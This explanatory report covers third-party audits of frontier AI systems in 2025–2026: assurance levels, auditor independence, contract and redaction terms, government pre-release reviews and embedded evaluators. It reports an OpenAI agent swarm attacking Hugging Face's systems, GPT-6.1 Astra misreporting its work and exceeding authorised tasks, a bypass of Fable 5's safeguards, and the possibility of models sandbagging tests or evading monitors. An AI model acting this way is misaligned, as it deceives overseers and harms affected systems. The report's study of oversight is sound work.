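# Public access to third-party audits of frontier AI systems

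## What third-party audits of frontier AI are and who reads them

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI system, an outside organisation examines the system, its safeguards or its developer's safety claims. Frontier systems are among the most capable of their time. Auditors test whether such a system could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, and whether it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Some also read internal documents and interview staff. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release, restrict or withhold a system. These decisions also affect people who have no agreement with the developer, which raises the question of who is entitled to read the audits.

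So far, who reads an audit depends mostly on private agreements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January proposal with more than forty authors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Many of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or campaign for more of them, so they may have an interest in promoting auditing, but their vocabulary is still useful.

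### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation measures or analyses some property of an AI system or of the company that runs it. Typically, researchers give the system questions or scenarios and study its responses. A verification determines whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. "Assessment" covers either or both.

In an audit, which is more demanding, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For a frontier AI audit, Brundage and colleagues require both evaluation and verification, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that strict definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist when they surveyed the field in December 2025, though they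 found a few early examples of its lightest form. One was a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit. Companies and governments use the term far more loosely, and in its broad sense "third-party audit" covers all of this outside work.

Readers of audits can easily mistake a sound finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole, which the paper calls an "abstraction error." For example, an auditor may establish that the flagship product is well controlled but not examine an internal model with wider permissions. Or the company may replace a safety filter two weeks later, and a report that was accurate at the time would no longer describe what customers are using.

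How much readers can rely on an audit depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can catch | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems |
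| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals; safety documentation; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All model internals and training data; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
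| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's account. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch a company that is lying, and AAL-4 takes its standard from arms-control verification. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that the top level would cost several million dollars a year, but called these estimates very uncertain.

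The levels matter to anyone outside the company because the sentence "independent experts tested this model" is true of all four.

### Who does the work, who pays and who opens the door

The field is small. By one estimate, reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, are prominent. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and both have tested models before release. Commercial firms are also entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, engaged the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Brundage and colleagues expect law firms, accountants and security testers to follow.

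These auditors are funded in different ways. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It has acknowledged, however, that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because they give it access to unreleased models and free use of expensive computing, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

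More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on 18 September on what independence should mean for auditors working inside AI companies. They called for auditors that are not owned or governed by a frontier developer, have no other significant business with one, and take no payment that depends on their findings. The Accenture arrangement, announced the same day, appears to conflict with the second condition, since NPR found that Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. But fully independent auditors may be hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers.

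The company grants access no matter who pays for the audit. This is also true for government institutes, because participation has been voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

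### What each reader can do with a finding

Company staff are the first to read an audit, and they are the only readers who can fix the system. Testing by the British and American institutes has found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which did not require anyone to publish the findings.

The board can delay a launch that management wants, which a safety engineer usually cannot do. It can also ask months later whether anyone fixed the problem.

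A regulator can compare developers, but it can compel them to change only where the law gives it that power.

Experts outside the company, such as other auditors and academics, can judge whether the tests measured what they were meant to. Their criticism is most useful when they can see the method and evidence as well as the conclusion. This group also includes engineers at rival developers, who may discover that their own system has a weakness the audit found.

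Other people can also act on an audit's findings. Customers can decline to buy, insurers can price the risk or refuse to cover it, and voters can press for a law. Journalists can ask why a company released a system despite a warning, but only if they know about the warning.

Brundage and colleagues would give these readers different amounts of detail. The board and relevant executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, and outsiders a standardised summary. This is practical because fixing a flaw requires more detail than knowing that it exists. But the board and executives also have the strongest commercial reason to play down a bad result, so outsiders would depend heavily on the summary being honest.

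### Full report, public report, system card

A full report contains the auditor's complete findings and evidence. Under the proposal, it states what the auditor examined, what was left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations about them, the reasoning, and recommended fixes. Another auditor with the unredacted text and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps.

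The public report is the version anyone can read, and it may be nearly the whole text or a summary of a page or two. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish the summary if the auditor attests that it is fair.

Often the public gets neither, only a mention in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model to describe its capabilities and risks. The developer writes the card and decides how much to say about an audit. Brundage and colleagues found public reporting "sparse and inconsistent": cards sometimes referred to outside evaluators only in general terms, frequently omitted the methods, and in some cases did not name the evaluator, so readers could not contact it with questions.

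Some evaluators do post their full reports on their own websites, and outsiders can learn details such as SecureBio's four days from the AEF-1 disclosures. But Conrad Stosz, chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR in autumn 2026 that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

A developer's own reports can be selective even when they are long. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

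### Why publication cannot replace expert access

Brundage and colleagues think the world could not properly judge AI companies even if they published more, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and many mean little without expert interpretation. They also expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or offer them only to selected customers, so tests of the public product would miss them. Criminals and hostile states already misuse AI, which gives companies reason to publish less about how an attack might work. As systems grow more complex, observers can learn less from the final output about how it was produced. A more capable system may also give deceptive answers or deliberately underperform during a test.

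Anthropic reasons similarly. It compares embedded assessment, in which the auditor's staff work inside the company, with the examiners regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, and the examiners are there to narrow that gap. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect, and one obvious difference is that a bank does not pick its examiners.

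Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tried to measure how much access to a model's internal workings helps auditors. The researchers trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, varying each network's size, the number of queries it had to work with, and how much inside access it received. More queries and a larger network helped more than inside access in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Inside access was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. In detecting lies by four large language models, the first layer of internal access was crucial and deeper layers added little. The first two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had built, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, they suggest that outsiders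 with ordinary access can do some kinds of audit well, and that the case for inside access is strongest where somebody, or the model, may be deceiving the auditor.

This argument concerns who examines the evidence and leaves open who may read the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues themselves take as their model industries where independent auditors study confidential records and publish findings that outsiders can rely on.

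### The pledges of September 2026

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors as the two reasons for slowing the development of more capable models. His first step was to introduce embedded evaluators, an outside team with ongoing, employee-like access that would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and look at training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, on 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

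If the problem with system cards is that the company chooses what goes in, the remedy is an auditor who can publish without the company editing the findings. Auditors gained access more easily than they gained that freedom. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Its other partnerships were at an earlier stage and came with more limited rights to publish.

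The US government had meanwhile taken up the idea of outside auditing. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four layers of controls:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they act as people intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to unintended hacking.
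2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company deals with the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to the accord's text, turning the steps into law may make sense over time. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators.

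The accord names only the board committee as a reader of the external auditor's report. The National Law Review pointed out that the accord sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications or independence and no requirement to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that its systems passed.

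## How audit findings enter decisions to release a system

Frontier developers make release decisions under a safety framework, a policy each company writes for itself that sets out which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do before releasing a model that has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual pattern. One example is OpenAI's June 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, as described in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

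1. The developer sets a threshold for a dangerous capability. One of OpenAI's thresholds for hacking ability is called "Critical".
2. It tests the model against the threshold. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below Critical.
3. It adds safeguards, which the framework requires once a model crosses a threshold. Sol had some without reaching Critical. In higher-risk conversations, a larger model reviews the exchange and can withhold the answer.
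4. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI had spent 700,000 hours of processor time attacking its own system and planned two more weeks of testing by people before the general launch.
5. It decides whether to release the model, and to whom. OpenAI began with a small group of customers, at the government's request.

Outside findings can enter the decision at any step before the last. Early on, a reviewer can check whether the company's tests measure the danger. A quiz about pathogens may show only that a model knows microbiology, and a hacking exercise may mostly test puzzle-solving. The Forum considers such reviews most valuable while the developer can still change the tests. Later, an outsider can rerun the company's tests, especially where a model fell just short of a threshold, or apply its own methods. Once the safeguards are in place, testers can try to get around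 them. A reviewer can also trace the company's reasoning from evidence to conclusion, looking for mistakes such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. This kind of review relies on documents, which describe how safeguards are supposed to work and may reveal little about how they hold up under attack.

The company decides whether to release a system. The Forum expresses the developers' view that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. Timing further limits outsiders' influence. METR (2026) tested the final version of Sol and published its evaluation on the day the limited preview began, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text. An evaluator who arrives that late can still argue for a delay or a stronger filter, but not for different training.

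### Four roles an audit can play

A developer may have to pass an audit before releasing a system. An audit may also inform a decision that is still open, confirm one the company has already made, or investigate after something has gone wrong. The last three uses all have documented cases from 2026. No American developer is known to have had to pass an outside audit that year before it could release a model, although two episodes came close.

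The outside testing of Claude Opus 5 is an example of the informing role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 24 July, covers evaluations from before its deployment. According to Zvi's commentary on the card, *Claude Opus 5*, the UK AI Security Institute contributed tests of hacking ability and found the model broadly similar to Mythos 5 but modestly worse. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, so an outside comparison of the two models is directly relevant to who should be able to use Opus 5. It is unclear whether the comparison changed anything about the release.

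The June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with stronger safeguards on Fable, has an example of external testing used to confirm a developer's own conclusion. Anthropic concluded that the model remained well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and added that external testing by METR "was consistent with this conclusion". Readers can learn from this that METR did not disagree, but not how different its results could have been and still counted as "consistent". Anthropic was also fairly confident about this question. In the next sentences, it called its judgment of whether the model could help create novel chemical or biological weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models. It cited no outside tester there, though a second opinion would have been worth more on that question.

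Some of the outside involvement described in system cards is not auditing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners. These partners may well have noticed faults, but trying out a product differs from examining its developer's safety claims. The card also treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model using more computing power for each answer. Similarly, Anthropic's argument for Opus 5 rested partly on its earlier judgment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Both shortcuts are reasonable, but they make it easy to mistake which model an outsider tested.

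### An investigation after release

Fable 5 is also an example of a system audited after an incident. Anthropic released it on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

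Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic therefore considered the bypass minor. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

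The public learned of that last judgment from the company whose product CAISI was testing. Even so, an outside finding led to a change in a model that was already on sale.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and internal tests

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. No outside auditor was reported to have pushed for this. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had shown more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that it had improved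 in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

Both articles draw on the same Wall Street Journal story, so they do not corroborate each other. Outsiders may also have tested Astra without the press learning of it. If the reports are right, a developer can act against its commercial interest on its own evidence, but the public then depends on the company to say what its standard is and how far a model fell short. If Astra had narrowly passed, outsiders might never have heard about the deception results.

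### The government's pre-release reviews

The two episodes that came close to an audit a developer must pass both involved the US government. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a system of reviews. The agencies were to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

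Agencies were also to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. Nondisclosure requirements would protect what the developer shared. The government may pass its assessments to developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

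CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reported. Trump's AI cybersecurity order gave the NSA the deciding role and made the benchmarks secret. *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (Insurance Journal, 2026) pointed out that the order gave no specifics on safety testing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) called the order voluntary "in form".

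Before this framework existed, the government had already restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls, a separate and binding power. On 26 June it let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote of working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In a letter to the company, seen by the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, he reserved the right to bring back "a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments included giving the government early access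 to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

Accounts differ on the government's role in the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI released it to about 20 partners, each approved by the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI told Fortune that it sent over names and got feedback. But Sam Altman had told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's summary of a report in The Information. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

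In August officials briefed a few technology companies on the finished framework and told them the government would not publish it. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials also planned a public event to promote it. Companies that were not at the meeting worried that they knew too little about the reviews to volunteer for them. The White House did not respond to Semafor's questions about its reasons.

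### Whether this amounts to licensing

The order describes the reviews as voluntary, but some people outside the government describe the system as licensing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in *What Should Be Done* that the order had created preapproval in practice and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get it. He predicted that every request for a general release would be refused until a safety standard existed.

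That prediction proved wrong within days, when the government allowed Fable 5 back on the market. His complaint about unknown requirements has held up better, because companies cannot use even a finished framework if they cannot read it.

For Fable 5, the commentators' label is close to literal, because the controls were binding on Anthropic and Lutnick referred to a licence in his letter. For Sol, the label rests on an inference that OpenAI was under pressure. The inference is fair, since OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after its main rival had lost two models overnight. Neither case establishes that every frontier model needs permission, and neither was an audit that a developer had to pass. The government acted against Fable 5 three days after its release, and in neither case did it publish criteria that would have let a company, or anyone else, tell a pass from a failure.

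### Do outside findings change releases?

A sceptic could conclude that outside audits mostly lend companies credibility, because the auditor usually cannot stop a launch but the company still gets to name an independent tester in its system card. Hatheway, writing about government vetting a month before the order, argued that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Another complaint is that if a company may release a model unless outsiders show that it is dangerous, every gap in the testing counts in favour of release, and no evaluator claims to be able to prove a frontier system safe.

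The public record probably makes audits look less effective than they are. When the British and American institutes found problems that developers fixed before release, the launches went ahead, so outsiders had little to notice. The Amazon researchers' report had large effects because a government acted on it, even though Anthropic considered the bypass minor. On this evidence, the effect of an outside finding depends less on how alarming it is than on whether someone with power over the release acts on it.

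Defenders of auditing reply that customers, insurers and governments rely on outside findings, so an audit can matter without blocking a launch. The evidence is strongest for governments, since CAISI's testers examined Fable's safeguards during the dispute over its return. The evidence for customers is weaker. Hatheway cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that independent evaluation would build confidence. However, being wary of AI does not necessarily lead people to read audits. None of the 2026 releases described here provides evidence that an insurer used an audit to set a price.

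A weak audit does more damage if people rely on it. A hospital that reads "consistent with this conclusion" as confirmation that a system is safe is worse off than one that knows nobody checked. People also bear the consequences of findings they could not read. Fable's customers lost access to it for almost three weeks, and the government's letter ordering the restriction gave no specific details of the security concern even to Anthropic, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026).

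## How contracts and redactions decide what the public sees

Auditors who want more access than the public has usually have to sign a contract with the developer, and the terms vary even for the same auditor and company. In the year starting November 2025, METR published findings about OpenAI under four quite different arrangements.

### From the non-disclosure agreement to publication

METR published a dated record of its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025. It concluded that, if trends held, the models OpenAI could develop over the next six months were unlikely to automate AI research or keep themselves running outside human control.

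The work took place under a non-disclosure agreement. Such contracts can bar auditors from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters, whose reporters have seen one. A developer can prevent a finding from being made by refusing access to anyone who will not sign. Once an auditor has signed, the agreement determines which facts they need permission to publish. METR considers some secrecy worthwhile because it lets developers share technical details they would otherwise withhold.

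The auditor and the developer also have to agree on the scope, and either can narrow it. For Codex-Max, METR chose to leave out the risk that a model might sabotage its own developer, partly because a convincing assessment could require much closer collaboration with OpenAI. Readers can easily miss a narrow scope, since questions left out of an audit don't appear as redactions in the report.

METR got access in stages. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and sent OpenAI a list of questions the next day. By the 10th it had answers to the most critical ones. On the 12th OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version it had just declared final, and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. Two days later METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report. Where METR could not check something itself, it relied on OpenAI's statements, for example that training had put no direct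 pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It assumed these statements were true without verifying them. At this stage, a developer can weaken a finding by answering late or vaguely, even if it never edits the report.

The auditor writes the draft but cannot include some of the evidence. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Codex-Max this was about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it adopted a ceiling of 20 hours, which it thought was still below what a catastrophe would require. Confidential information from OpenAI helped convince METR that the ceiling was high enough. Readers can follow the published projection, but they have to trust METR about the confidential information.

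OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to review and approve the text. METR and OpenAI informally understood this review as a check for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish whatever it had learned through access that had since become public, so a developer loses control of many ordinary test results when it releases the model.

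A developer that objects to a passage may remove it or ask the auditor to. The two are likely to argue because, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk. The auditor decides how hard to argue, and the contract determines whether it can tell readers that something is missing.

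The auditor can publish its own report, or the developer can describe the results in its system card. OpenAI wrote in its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it reports outside assessors' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". The developer may also influence when results are published. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, include "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, this term means a delay that gives a company time to fix a flaw before outsiders learn how to exploit it.

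### Terms of five METR reports

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had the same approval clause as the Codex-Max report. Three other publications had different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. In August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reported on the Hugging Face attack. The two organisations also piloted an embedded assessment at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August and published a summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

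| Report | What the company could do to the text | What the auditors told readers about changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Approve the text, and block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information | OpenAI's review changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The same | The same |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | No approval of the report; each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or exit silently before approving any for release | Except where noted, no other redacted information was important to the conclusions |
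| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Redact non-public information and give feedback on the draft | OpenAI's feedback led to edits of structure, emphasis, clarity and tone; the report lost nothing else important to its conclusions |
| Summer pilot at OpenAI, October 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a broad public summary of a 61-page internal report | The auditors could not independently disclose redactions |

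The companies had the least formal power over the Frontier Risk Report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication without asking for approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies still controlled the non-public evidence, because METR had first written a private report for each company, and each then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. A company could also have METR present a fact without naming the company. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer choosing between two of them would learn little about which was safer.

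METR opened the published text with a redaction statement, but it flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. It did not flag companies' removal of "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, so a quick reader could overestimate how much the statement covers.

Because of the silent exit, readers of a report on four companies could not tell whether a fifth had taken part for a month and then left. A company with bad results would have the strongest reason to leave, so a collection of reports on these terms may make the industry look better than it is. The option may also have made it easier for four rivals to agree to take part. An auditor's withdrawal, by contrast, can be public. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the models that Apollo has tested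 for deception and related behaviour, records that it declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

METR called the lack of an approval right in the four-company pilot a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR's next evaluation of an OpenAI model, Sol, again had an approval clause.

The Hugging Face report shows that a company's formal right to approve a report is a poor guide to how much the company changes it. METR had denied altering the tone of the Codex-Max and Sol reports, both of which OpenAI had to approve. But Reuters reported that METR and Redwood did alter the tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of those edits may simply have made the report fairer or easier to read. OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could examine. They had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three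 visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

Readers learned least about redactions in the summer pilot, even though the auditors had deep access. One researcher from each organisation could consult OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff, under escort and on OpenAI-supplied devices. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a summary. People who read only the summary cannot tell whether it condenses the report fairly or omits something important. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood disclosed this restriction and expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

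### The October negotiations

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that auditors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what auditors could publish. To keep secrets from reaching a rival, the companies discussed having employees watch the auditors at work and barring auditors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One person said Anthropic's talks with some auditors appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

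Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. The company said it had made clear, in current talks with auditors it had worked with before, that the auditors controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new auditors, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the auditors learned how its models operated and the two sides established a working relationship.

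OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that auditors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

OpenAI's description does not fit its own summer pilot. METR and Redwood reported later in October that they could not independently disclose the pilot's redactions. The pilot ended before OpenAI made its September promises, so its terms may have been an exception or an older practice. Anthropic's approach has a different problem. The reports Anthropic would approve are those from new auditors, which have little reputation of their own for readers to rely on.

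The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. Technology companies commonly stop contractors from sharing confidential information, and the field is so small that rivals will often want the same auditors. But because the field is so small, a ban on working for two developers at once would make experienced auditors harder to find.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments.

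- Apollo Research will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement, which Zvi quotes, concedes that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.
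- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will tell the public what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce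 can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

Transluce has editorial control of its public report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can then say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. If it found serious deception in a model that OpenAI then decided not to release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, the board's committee would read about it but the public would not.

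### Apollo's rules on redactions and employees' statements

Apollo plans two public reports, one on whether training encourages subversion and another on tests, internal use and the chances of detecting subversion. Under the terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It could therefore report that OpenAI's monitors would miss a certain kind of behaviour and tell readers that the transcripts proving this had been redacted.

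OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but again not because it might reflect badly on the company. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported these terms, citing TechCrunch. A ban on withholding information for reputational reasons is hard to enforce, because much of what would embarrass an AI company is also confidential, and OpenAI could cite confidentiality instead. Apollo's right to describe what it could not see or publish is probably the stronger protection. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

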